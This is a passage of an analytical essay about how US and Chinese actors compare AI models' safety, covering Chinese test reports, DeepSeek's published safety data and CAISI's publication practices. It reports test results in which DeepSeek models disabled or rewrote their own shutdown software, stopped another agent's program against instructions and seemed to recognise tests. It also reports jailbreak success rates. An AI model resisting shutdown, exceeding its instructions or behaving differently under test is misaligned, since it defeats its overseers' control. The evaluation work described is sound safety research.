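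In the posts that ChinaTalk quotes, nobody disputes the bioweapons result or asks how Anthropic got it, although Amodei had given few details of the test.

Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so the bloggers had reason to be suspicious. But Amodei was open about wanting to hold China back, and his essay on export controls didn't rely on safety scores. The charge of using safety as a shield better fits Jack Clark's later testimony to Congress, in which he led into a call for tighter chip controls by citing missing safeguards.

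A third WeChat author, who read Amodei more closely, took him to mean that a larger American lead would give the United States more time to make its own AI safe, so containing China comes before safety. The author objected that this argument "subtly shifts responsibility for AI safety risks onto China". This objection is stronger than the one about hegemony, because American companies choose how fast they develop AI, whatever China does.

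According to ChinaTalk, several articles treated Amodei's worries as proof that China had become a serious competitor. A user of the microblogging site Weibo pointed out that Claude's refusals already annoyed many people. Those people might prefer a model that refuses less.

*Red Lines*, the American think-tank report that proposed the 72-hour assessments (CNAS, 2026), got a similar reception in September 2026. The Chinese journal *Wenhua Zongheng* translated parts of it, and the business site Huxiu republished the translation with the journal's preface. In the preface, the journal attributes the report to "adversarial" thinking and says the supposed security threats are ultimately a way of lobbying the American government to suppress China. It asks readers to read the report critically and not to take it as objective fact.

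The preface also argues that American hawks object to Chinese AI because cheap Chinese models threaten the US monopoly on technology that the rest of the world uses. The United States has long controlled payment networks, satellite positioning and operating systems, and it can use them as weapons, as it did when it restricted Russia's access to American software after the invasion of Ukraine. Two months after the preface, two House committees made nearly the same argument about China when they compared Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment. Both arguments rest on the premise that a country can exploit other people's dependence on its technology, and neither relies on safety scores.

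The journal didn't dispute the report's test results. It included the finding that DeepSeek-R1 had refused harmful hacking requests less than half as often as GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.5, though the Chinese text attributes the judgment that these requests are harmful to "the American side". Huxiu's headline presented the report as good news, saying that American hawks had made a rare admission of losing ground on two fronts.

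### What officials have answered

It is hard to find any reply from China's Foreign Ministry or state media to CAISI's September 2025 study of DeepSeek, in English or Chinese, though one may exist. They have replied to other accusations.

In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services. Defence Ministry spokesman Zhang Xiaogang called the claim a "slander and smear", China Daily reported (Jiang, 2025, *China refutes report linking AI firm to military use*). That November, two months after CAISI's study, the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) defended DeepSeek against the charge that it had merely imitated others, saying experts had recognised its original engineering "through rigorous evaluations". The passage is about research, not safeguards.

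Chinese officials used their strongest language about distillation. In July 2026, after reports that American officials might impose sanctions over it, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson called such threats "a typical form of AI hegemony", according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, provides the full statement in English as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. It notes that the ministry both denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was common in both countries. The two claims are compatible, since companies often distil their own models, but the ministry could still rely on the second if the first turned out to be wrong.

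In September, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning rejected an American intelligence advisory on distillation. Mao said that China's AI came from technological self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

Officials may have answered these accusations because the claims involved theft or military links and could lead to penalties, while CAISI's study carried none. A ministry can also deny theft in a short statement, but a convincing reply to the study would have needed competing measurements.

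Chinese academics have given longer answers. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University responded to a House Select Committee report about how China acquires AI technology. Xiao's *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* argues that new barriers raised in the name of national security could stifle AI development around the world. This response accepts that security matters but objects to the harm the barriers could do, which is more useful than calling the report a smear.

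### Few Chinese tests of American models

Two prominent warnings by Chinese leaders were about AI and competition in general, not American models. On 21 January 2025, the day after DeepSeek released R1, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that unchecked global competition in AI was a serious risk, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Xi Jinping later spoke at the World AI Conference about the risk of losing control of AI. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* identifies this as Xi's first known mention of that risk for AI specifically, but expresses doubt that China's leaders mean by it what AI safety researchers do.

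China also has no obvious counterpart to CAISI. Its AI safety institute, CNAISDA, is a consortium of existing research institutions, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* found no clear sign that it was a formal government office.

CAICT, a government research institute, runs regular safety evaluations. Its 2026 programme includes tests of coding models, development platforms, smartphones and agents, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. These look more like product tests for Chinese industry than a comparison of countries. CAICT's benchmark originally included questions about a model's desire for power and hostility to humanity, but ChinAI's *Abandoned?* found that the update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. The same review found that the public ranking for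 Flames, another Chinese safety benchmark, still showed results from 2023.

Chinese researchers often include American models in their tests, but the results rarely support the claim that American AI is unsafe. GPT-4 led both 2023 rankings, and when a team based mostly at Tsinghua measured political bias, only Chinese models showed a statistically significant lean.

ELBench, the 2026 test of models for Chinese education, is the closest Chinese counterpart to CAISI's DeepSeek study, because the American models did much worse on refusals than most of the Chinese general-purpose ones. It shares a weakness with CAISI's narrative test, since one country's political sensitivities help decide what counts as a failure. But politics can't explain why the American models refused fewer universally harmful requests, and that result should be checked with a different set of requests.

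Such tests are probably scarce because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China. Chinese officials therefore have no popular American chatbot to ban, and a poor score for one would be of little use to them.

### Fangcun AI's shutdown tests

In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua, published tests of DeepSeek's new V4.1 Flash-1017. The group ran 34 evaluations of whether an agent using the model would exceed its instructions, evade oversight or improperly influence people. The model did better than earlier V4 models in several evaluations, including scenarios involving blackmail or access to dangerous tools, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne.

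In the most widely quoted result, the model disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests when it was warned that shutdown was imminent but had not been told to allow it. When the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown, the figure fell to 2%. Blanco (2026), in *DeepSeek desactiva su propio apagado en 39% de tests*, explains that the model was working through maths questions on a simulated computer, where it could edit the shutdown program. Fangcun's researchers concluded that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution".

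Another result, which is harder to excuse, came during a long task, when the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although its instructions said not to interfere with it. The news reports don't say how often this happened.

Fangcun said that it had received no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek. It used the company's public service between 4 and 25 October. The model came out only on 17 October, so the earliest tests were presumably of older models. But Fangcun does work with other developers. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tencent had Fangcun help test the Hy4 model before release. A group that wants such work has reason to look rigorous but also to avoid alarming its clients.

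### Concordia AI's assessment and monitoring

DeepSeek itself paid for the next tests, which Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, designed and ran. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in late November, covers the August version of V4 Pro. The two companies agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek had no right to revise or veto the findings. A consultancy may still hope for repeat business, but this report was not flattering.

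Concordia AI tested the April and August versions of the model for cyber, biological and chemical misuse, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It found the August version much safer. But when attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100.

For the assessment, Concordia AI also ran the same model with and without external guardrails, a comparison missing from CAISI's test of GLM-5.2. The guardrails raised the model's scores under attack by between 18.2 and 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. The model rewrote shutdown programs in 40% of relevant cases without the guardrails and 12% with them.

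Concordia AI's result makes guardrails look more effective than FAR.AI's attacks on DeepSeek's official service did. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Concordia AI used different attacks and perhaps a different version of the model or its filters.

The comparison also included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. V4 Pro had weaker dangerous capabilities than the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas. Concordia AI warned that a less capable model isn't necessarily less risky to deploy, because its safeguards may be weaker. A Chinese official could have used the result to say that American AI was more dangerous, much as Lutnick had used DeepSeek's lower scores to claim American dominance.

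Fangcun's 39% and Concordia AI's 40% are for different models, so they don't confirm each other. Both groups also noticed that the models often seemed to recognise a test. Concordia AI saw this frequently on a shutdown benchmark and advised caution about the results. It is unclear whether this would make models look safer or less safe. A model that recognises a test might behave well to pass, or it might edit the shutdown program because it treats the exercise as a puzzle.

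Concordia AI also operates the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which it describes as the first in China run by a third party. The platform uses benchmarks, adversarial tests and data analysis to assess misuse and loss-of-control risks in leading models. Regular monitoring could show whether Chinese safeguards are improving, but only if enough of the tests stay the same from one round to the next. CAISI's reports can't easily show improvement because they cover different risks each time.

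Some Chinese academics want testing like this to become routine. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, Dong calls for models to be rigorously tested before release for whether they can write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge or deceive people. The new assessments are already closer than China's 2024 testing standard to what American evaluators measure. However, Concordia AI's five areas do not include political slant or agent hijacking, so they cannot be used to check CAISI's hijacking results for DeepSeek.

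### How the press reported the Chinese tests

The CAISI study and the two Chinese assessments differed in more than the nationality of the testers:

| | CAISI, September 2025 | Fangcun AI, October 2026 | Concordia AI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Government agency | Independent group | Consultancy |
| Paid for by | US government | Not DeepSeek | DeepSeek |
| How it ran DeepSeek's models | Downloaded weights | DeepSeek's public service | Through an API, with and without guardrails |
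| Main comparison | American models | Earlier DeepSeek models | The previous V4 Pro, two Chinese rivals and one American model |

Politicians in Washington treated the CAISI study as evidence about an adversary. Axios wrote that the study could help "China hawks" in Congress who wanted to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, hoped it would win more bipartisan support for a bill to impose that ban.

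Journalists covered the Chinese tests mainly as stories about a company or a type of model. Reuters began its report on Fangcun's tests with the improvements in DeepSeek's safety controls, then listed the failures. It called the work "an unusual public assessment by a Chinese group" of a Chinese model, and linked it to worries in several countries about controlling AI agents. Stan's headline on the Concordia AI assessment emphasised that DeepSeek had paid for the test. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) presented the same results as a problem with open-weight models and a question for businesses that host their own.

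Coverage of the Chinese tests wasn't always more careful. Blanco's headline gives the 39% shutdown figure without the 2%, much as earlier headlines gave R1's 100% in Cisco's test without Llama's 96%. Further down, Blanco reports that Fangcun's results for DeepSeek were close to those for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. If that is right, a headline about DeepSeek alone is misleading.

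How the testers presented their work probably explains much of the difference in coverage. The Commerce Department presented its study as a contest with an adversary and gave reporters Lutnick's statement to quote. Neither Chinese group seems to have offered reporters anything similar. American testers outside government aren't always covered in nationalist terms either. Stan, for example, mentions FAR.AI's findings alongside Concordia AI's as similar concerns about the same model. It may matter more that a government published the CAISI study than that Americans ran it. These are only a few articles, all from outside mainland China, so they can't show how Chinese readers received the tests.

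DeepSeek did not respond to requests for comment on either Chinese test. On 3 December, about a week after Concordia AI's assessment, DeepSeek announced plans for criteria to restrict public access to its flagship models, according to The News International's *DeepSeek sets limits on open-source models as global AI safety fears intensify* (2026). The timing alone doesn't show that the tests influenced these plans.

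## Do national comparisons lead developers to do more safety work?

A developer whose model does badly in a widely reported comparison has reason to improve it, because the result is embarrassing and may drive away customers. If developers respond this way, even an unfair comparison could do some good. Headlines about Cisco's test of R1 left out that Llama had done almost as badly, but they could still have pushed DeepSeek to train its models to refuse harmful requests more reliably.

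An improvement after a national comparison doesn't prove that the comparison caused it, because AI models change quickly for many reasons. The comparison is a more likely cause if the developer improved on the behaviour that the testers measured, and by more than similar developers that weren't singled out. Suppose the success rate of attacks on DeepSeek's models fell from 100% to 60% in a year, while the rate for similar developers that weren't singled out fell from 90% to 70%. DeepSeek's rate would probably have fallen by about 20 points anyway, so the publicity would explain only the other 20.

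It is hard to check whether national comparisons lead developers to do more safety work, because criticism of "Chinese AI" applies to every Chinese developer at once and leaves few uncriticised ones to compare them with. Grouping developers by country probably also weakens their incentive to improve safety. Z.ai can strengthen its safeguards and still share the blame for flaws in DeepSeek's, and several of the restrictions proposed in Washington would cover Z.ai's models regardless of their safety scores.

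### The Ease of Doing Business index

Researchers have had longer to study country rankings in fields other than AI. The World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index, first published as a full ranking in 2006, scored countries on how quickly and cheaply companies could comply with their regulations. Bank staff explained the appeal of a single rank in a report: "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win".

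Many governments did try to improve their rank. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) reports that more than 50 countries had committees that used the index to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, these countries made an average of 2.7 reforms a year and rose 11 places, while the others made 1.2 and fell 13. This comparison may exaggerate the committees' effect, because governments already keen on reform may have been more likely to set one up. The data also showed only which committees existed by 2015, so some may have been formed after the reforms.

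Doshi and colleagues also checked whether countries cut red tape faster once the full ranking appeared. After allowing for the existing trend, they found a break in 2006 for two of four measures, the number of procedures needed to start a business and the cost of starting one. The immediate effects were about 2% and 5%, with fairly weak evidence for each (p between 0.06 and 0.07). The Bank had already been publishing the underlying data for several years, which would make a sudden break harder to see. But the Bank ranked nearly every country at once, so there was no unranked group for comparison.

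An experiment gives better evidence of why governments cared. Researchers described an unnamed emerging economy to 150 American investment professionals and asked them to rate, on a seven-point scale, how likely they were to recommend investing there. Some learned that the country ranked 30th, some that it ranked 130th, and some saw no rank. A rank of 130 lowered the average answer by about one point compared with no rank, though the gap shrank to 0.6 points (p ≈ 0.10) after the researchers controlled for the investors' backgrounds. A rank of 30 made no clear difference. If AI customers react the same way, a developer has a good reason to avoid coming last but little reason to come first.

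None of this shows that the reforms were useful. The index measured formal rules, and an earlier study found that companies in some low-ranked countries got construction permits faster than companies in higher-ranked ones. Doshi and colleagues compare the reforms to "teaching to the test" and take no position on their quality.

The people who compiled the ranking also came under pressure. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), a law firm's report to the Bank's board, describes how staff raised China's rank in the 2018 edition after the final draft put it 85th, down from 78th. Chinese officials had complained about the ranking for months, and the Bank was negotiating with its member countries for more capital. Aides to the Bank's president had staff calculate China's rank with Hong Kong's data included, which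 would have raised it to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, rejected that option for political reasons. Staff eventually changed three of China's data points, and China finished 78th again.

The investigators did not accuse Chinese officials of doing anything improper. Georgieva disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role, according to *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*. The investigators also described improper changes to the 2020 data for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. The World Bank (2021) discontinued the *Doing Business* report in September 2021.

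The index is only a partial guide to how AI developers respond to national comparisons. The Bank published its criteria, so a government could see which rule to change and change it. CAISI keeps its safety questions private, and the developers it tests can change only their own models, not their whole country's reputation.

### What DeepSeek published in Nature

The safety work most likely to have been a response to the comparisons is the report that DeepSeek published with its R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025. DeepSeek's researchers rated R1's safety as "moderate", comparable with GPT-4o's, in the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). They also acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, and that its reasoning ability could make those plans more workable.

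The details are in a longer version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The researchers wrote 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English, covering discrimination, crime, harmful behaviour and ethics. They asked each question directly, then combined the questions at random with 2,232 jailbreak templates. GPT-4o judged the answers:

| Model | Unsafe answers to direct questions | Unsafe answers to jailbroken questions |
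|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 with DeepSeek's filter | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

R1 was about as safe as GPT-4o on direct questions, but under jailbreaks it gave nearly three times as many unsafe answers as GPT-4o. R1 also scored only 35.0% for safety on HarmBench, the benchmark Cisco had taken its requests from, while GPT-4o scored 72.7%. DeepSeek attributed the low score to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. Even so, DeepSeek's own figures largely confirm what Cisco and others had found about the bare model.

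The table also compares R1 with V3, which Cisco's test did not do. Both models come from the same base model, but R1 was far easier to jailbreak, so the difference probably comes from their later training. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a separate study of R1, also found some evidence that it was substantially less safe than V3.

DeepSeek's filter made a big difference in this test. It checks each user's message against a list of keywords, then has V3 review any flagged conversation against 11 standards and decide whether to withdraw the answer. Together, R1 and the filter were blunt, rejecting 87.3% of the jailbroken questions. DeepSeek did useful safety work by publishing the instructions it gives V3 for these reviews and advising anyone hosting R1 to build a similar filter.

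Peer review explains the report more directly than bad publicity does. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek added details about the model's safety in response to comments from Nature's peer reviewers. The timing also fits bad publicity as a cause, since Dyos and other journalists had covered Cisco's result by early February 2025, and DeepSeek collected some of the scores in its report from a public leaderboard in April. The reviewers may have asked about safety because of the headlines, but they could easily have asked without them.

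The report was also mainly a disclosure about the R1 that DeepSeek had released in January, whose weights remained as easy to jailbreak as before. DeepSeek had written the questions and run the test itself. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, which criticized the paper, called for independent auditing. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to assess a later model, but that assessment came out only in November 2026.

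### Did the models improve?

If the comparisons worked, DeepSeek's later models should have been harder to jailbreak than R1. Most testers use different questions each time, but a few have put an older and a newer model from the same Chinese developer through the same test:

| Developer | Older model | Newer model | Tester | Result for the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 | R1 | DeepSeek | Worse: 86% unsafe answers under jailbreaks, up from 36% |
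| DeepSeek | R1 | R1-0528 | CAISI | Better, but it still complied with 94% of jailbroken requests |
| DeepSeek | R1-0528 | V3.1 | CAISI | Worse |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro, April 2026 | V4 Pro, August 2026 | Concordia AI | Much better, though adapted jailbreaks still lowered its scores sharply |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B | Qwen3 VL 32B | Holistic AI | Better: it resisted 84% of jailbreaks, up from 32% |

DeepSeek had released both V3 and R1 before the bad publicity, so the change between them is only a baseline. R1-0528 came out in May 2025, about four months after Cisco's test, and was somewhat more resistant than R1, as the hypothesis predicts. But V3.1, released later that year, was less resistant than R1-0528. DeepSeek's clearest improvement came in August 2026, a year and a half after the headlines. By then its models could do much more damage, which would have given the company a reason to improve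 them even without the publicity.

Alibaba seems to have improved without similar pressure, since the early headlines were about DeepSeek. The figures for its Qwen models, reported in TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge*, come from Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software. They are only rough evidence, because one model specialises in reasoning and the other in images. The jailbreaks were probably not very strong either, as a DeepSeek model resisted 87% of them. In the same test, MiniMax's M2 resisted every jailbreak, as Claude did, while Moonshot's Kimi K2 resisted 42%. Chinese developers clearly responded differently to the same national criticism.

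Z.ai is the other developer whose results don't fit the hypothesis well. Its GLM-5.2 did better on CAISI's safety tests than DeepSeek's models, although DeepSeek had received most of the criticism. If embarrassment were the main cause of improvement, one would expect DeepSeek's models to do better. However, CAISI hasn't published results for an older GLM model on those tests, so Z.ai's earlier models may already have been safer than DeepSeek's.

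### Few published results

Comparisons might also push developers to publish more of their own testing. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) reported that industry experts hoped the Nature paper would encourage other Chinese companies to be more open about safety.

By September 2026, there was little sign that national comparisons had led Chinese developers to do more safety work. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results published by the time they launched. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models, although the companies could have tested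 them privately.

These totals show that publishing safety results at launch was still far from normal in China 20 months after R1, but they can't show whether the comparisons had any effect. More than half of the period was before R1, and the news report doesn't break the count down by year. If most of the 31 results appeared in 2026, disclosure could have been rising quickly from almost nothing. There is also no equivalent count for American companies.

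Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, part of the university's transparency index, gave the company a point for listing the risks it considered and another for naming a training method meant to reduce them. DeepSeek did not earn the points for publishing risk test results at release, saying whether outsiders had tested the model beforehand, showing that the training had reduced the risks, or setting a level of risk that would delay a release.

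The entry's statement that DeepSeek provided no information about risk evaluations is too strong, because the supplement to the Nature paper, which the entry cites elsewhere, contains the safety report. But the index requires developers to publish their results when they release a model, and DeepSeek did so about eight months late. The index hadn't covered DeepSeek before, so this score can't be compared with an earlier one.

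Some promises of safety work predate the comparisons. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies signed safety commitments in December 2024, the month before R1, so bad publicity about R1 can't have caused them to sign. Any testing they did later may have been an attempt to keep those commitments. By SemiAnalysis's count, though, the commitments did not make publishing the results routine.

### Other reasons to improve

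Chinese regulation is a strong rival explanation, especially for filters, because it already required safety assessments before R1 came out. One of the 11 standards in DeepSeek's filter is compliance with local policies and laws, and another covers weapons, drugs and cybercrime. The same filter can satisfy Chinese regulators and address some of the foreign criticism. Regulation would also help explain why DeepSeek protected its own service so much better than the weights it released.

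Chinese testers may have helped developers improve safety without embarrassing them. According to ChinAI, CAICT published its first AI safety evaluations in April 2024. In July 2025 it released evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including two DeepSeek models. CAICT found serious risks in some tests but anonymised most of the results, according to ChinAI. A developer that learned of a flaw this way could fix it without public pressure.

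Business customers may influence developers' safety work more than national rankings do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, and the three most transparent all sold mainly to businesses. Companies that buy AI often want to know how it was built and tested, whichever country it comes from.

There is little evidence that DeepSeek lost many customers because of its bad safety scores. Downloads of its models surged in 2025 despite them. Many users evidently cared more about price and ability, or hadn't heard about the scores. The governments that banned DeepSeek's app did so mostly because of concerns about data, so refusing harmful requests more reliably would not have changed their decisions.

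A stock market listing could also make a company more careful, because investors and regulators want to know about its risks. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, the first major Chinese AI developer to do so, according to CAISI. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) described Z.ai as more transparent than its Chinese peers and credited it with building some of its safety research into products. But Z.ai published no safeguard results for GLM-5.2 in June, so the listing did not make it report them for every model.

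Chinese models might also pick up refusals from safer American ones through distillation. DeepSeek acknowledges in *DeepSeek-R1* that the web pages used to train V3's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it denies including them deliberately. Some of those answers were presumably refusals, but they can't have been enough to protect R1, which was trained from the same base and gave unsafe answers to 86% of jailbroken questions. Anthropic has argued that distilled models usually lose the original's safeguards, but neither side has tested the models before and after distillation.

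The simplest explanation for the most recent safety work is that the models had become more dangerous. Z.ai, for example, said it delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking ability. It may also have wanted to avoid more bad press, but the stated reason is enough to explain the delay.

These pressures overlapped, and some could have worked together. For example, a business customer might read about CAISI's results and then ask DeepSeek for better safeguards. To separate the effects, researchers would need repeated scores for several Chinese developers on one fixed test, starting before R1's release. The results published so far are too scattered for that.

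### Did American developers change anything?

No American developer appears to have said that a comparison with Chinese models led it to change its safeguards. That isn't surprising, because most of the comparisons made American companies look good, as CAISI's DeepSeek study did for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Meta is a more useful case because the headlines about Cisco's test left out its Llama model. Wan and colleagues found that Meta's transparency score fell by 29 points between 2024 and 2025, about half its previous total. The Future of Life Institute reported that by July 2026 Meta had published a more detailed safety framework and was paying outsiders to report flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. Neither change is obviously connected to Cisco's test. If Meta did more safety work after 2025 without being singled out, that weakens the argument that DeepSeek needed public criticism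 to do the same.

Other large American developers also scored lower on Stanford's transparency index in the year of the R1 comparisons. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Google's by six, Anthropic's by five and Amazon's by two. Stanford had changed many of its indicators, so some of these declines may reflect a harder test. Transparency is a partial measure of safety work, since a company can improve its safeguards while saying less about them.

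The index's earlier history suggests that ranking individual companies can work better than comparing countries. Its average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, after Stanford asked developers to submit reports and discussed the results with them. Each developer scored in both years disclosed information it had previously kept private, on an average of 16.6 indicators. Much of the rise came from these reports, and the average fell back to 41 in 2025. Each company could also raise its own score regardless of what its competitors did.

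Wan and colleagues noticed that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the 2025 index. They suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to aim for a high one, like a country whose investors punish a bad rank but don't reward a good one. A comparison with DeepSeek's models gives American companies even less incentive to improve, because they can avoid coming last without doing so.

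## Do national comparisons distort what is tested and published?

Comparing countries can also affect the tests themselves. A government that wants to make a rival look bad has a reason to be selective about which models it examines, what it looks for and which results it releases. The clearest imbalance so far is in publication. Since June 2026 the US government has published assessments of three Chinese models and none devoted to an American one. But the imbalance began before then, and rivalry with China explains only part of it.

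### The order to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order requiring several agencies, including the National Security Agency, to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. A week later the Wall Street Journal, relying on unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials were increasingly worried that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and CAISI would continue testing models privately. The White House statement that Gizmodo quotes doesn't mention the pause.

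| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 May | CAISI publishes its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order |
| 9 June | The Wall Street Journal reports the pause |
| 26 June | Senator Ted Budd asks the White House to let CAISI publish |
| 17 July | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.2, completed on 8 July |
| 23 July | CAISI and UK AISI publish their assessment of Kimi K3 |
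| 13 August | Representative Ro Khanna asks the Commerce Department about the pause |
| 17 September | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.3 |

Senator Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd 2026). He argued that published findings help other researchers, and praised CAISI for showing the public how Chinese models compare with American ones and for warning businesses about flaws in DeepSeek's models. In this case, the rivalry was an argument for openness. CAISI's reports would presumably have been harder to defend to the Trump administration if they had mostly described faults in American products.

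The GLM-5.2 report came out three weeks later, though there is no evidence that the letter caused this. Either the pause had ended by then or it never covered Chinese models. The second explanation fits what followed, because as of early December, NIST's list of CAISI's publications contained no separate assessment of an American model after the order. The July reports include American models only for comparison with Chinese ones.

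The unit still publishes some of its work, but the public has not had a report on an American model. On 8 November the Associated Press overstated the change when it reported that the unit had stopped publishing its research, in a story carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The unit had published its GLM-5.3 assessment in September, and two weeks after the story it released draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the help a model gives people beyond what they already know. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

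### An older imbalance

NIST's list also has no separate assessment of an American model for the year before the order. The last one listed was a joint test with the British institute before a model's release. It dates from the Biden administration, when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute. Under Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, CAISI was to collaborate with American developers, but to evaluate Chinese models and publish the results where appropriate.

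CAISI tested American models privately. In May 2026 it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, the Miami Herald reported. By then it had published three reports covering five Chinese models. Even counting the few reports from the Biden years, most of those 40 evaluations must have stayed private.

Selective publication can mislead readers even if every test is careful and every published result is accurate. Suppose an agency tests ten American and ten Chinese models, and three from each country fail. If it publishes only the Chinese results, readers will see three Chinese failures and no American ones.

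CAISI has ordinary reasons to treat American and Chinese developers differently. American companies give it access voluntarily, sometimes before a model's release, and might stop if it published every flaw. Chinese developers publish their weights, so CAISI needs no permission and breaks no confidence. Secrecy about dangerous abilities is a weaker reason. CAISI's reports on Chinese models give scores without explaining how to carry out an attack, and the GLM-5.2 report includes hacking scores for Mythos Preview, the kind of model that had worried officials. Those scores would have been just as safe to publish in a report about Mythos itself.

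The classified process will make American models still harder for outsiders to compare with Chinese ones. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that, under the June order, the NSA's director helps to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. The federation objects that nobody outside the government can catch a mistake. The White House finalised a related framework for testing models in August, but it was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

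### The delayed R1 results

The US government has also held back results that would have embarrassed a Chinese company. Daniel Remler writes in Just Security that CAISI first tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results "languish[ed] internally for months" because the Commerce Department's leaders couldn't decide what to do with them.

Only Remler has described this, but Remler was at the State Department at the time and favours publishing such results. The account counts against the idea that Washington releases any bad news it has about Chinese models. R1 came out on the day Trump took office, so the department's new leaders may not yet have decided what the testing unit was for.

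The delay also left journalists and politicians relying on companies' tests, such as Cisco's, until CAISI published its evaluation in September 2025. A government report in February could have given them a larger comparison before the headlines about R1 had shaped opinion.

### Changes at the top of CAISI

CAISI had little stable leadership during the dispute. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that observers attributed the decision partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. He was the third testing chief to leave in about a year, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over temporarily, and CAISI still had no permanent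 leader in November.

Khanna's letter asks why the White House "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall, although it says elsewhere that Fall resigned.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the unit's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could now alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the unit more influence and money. So far the complaint is about withheld reports. That differs from the case of China's business ranking, in which World Bank staff changed the data.

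CAISI's small budget also explains some of the gaps, because it can't test every important model for everything. The Associated Press reports that CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times CAISI's, but it counts half of a $10 million loan as part of CAISI's funding, so the two figures roughly agree.

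### Narrative tests, required and then missing

Politicians also influence what the tests cover. The AI Action Plan told CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points. It gave no equivalent instruction to examine whether American models repeat the US government's positions.

The instruction seems to have affected CAISI's choice of tests at first. Its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking included a narrative test but no tests for jailbreaks or hijacking, which would have been more useful to a company that wanted to run an agent on Kimi.

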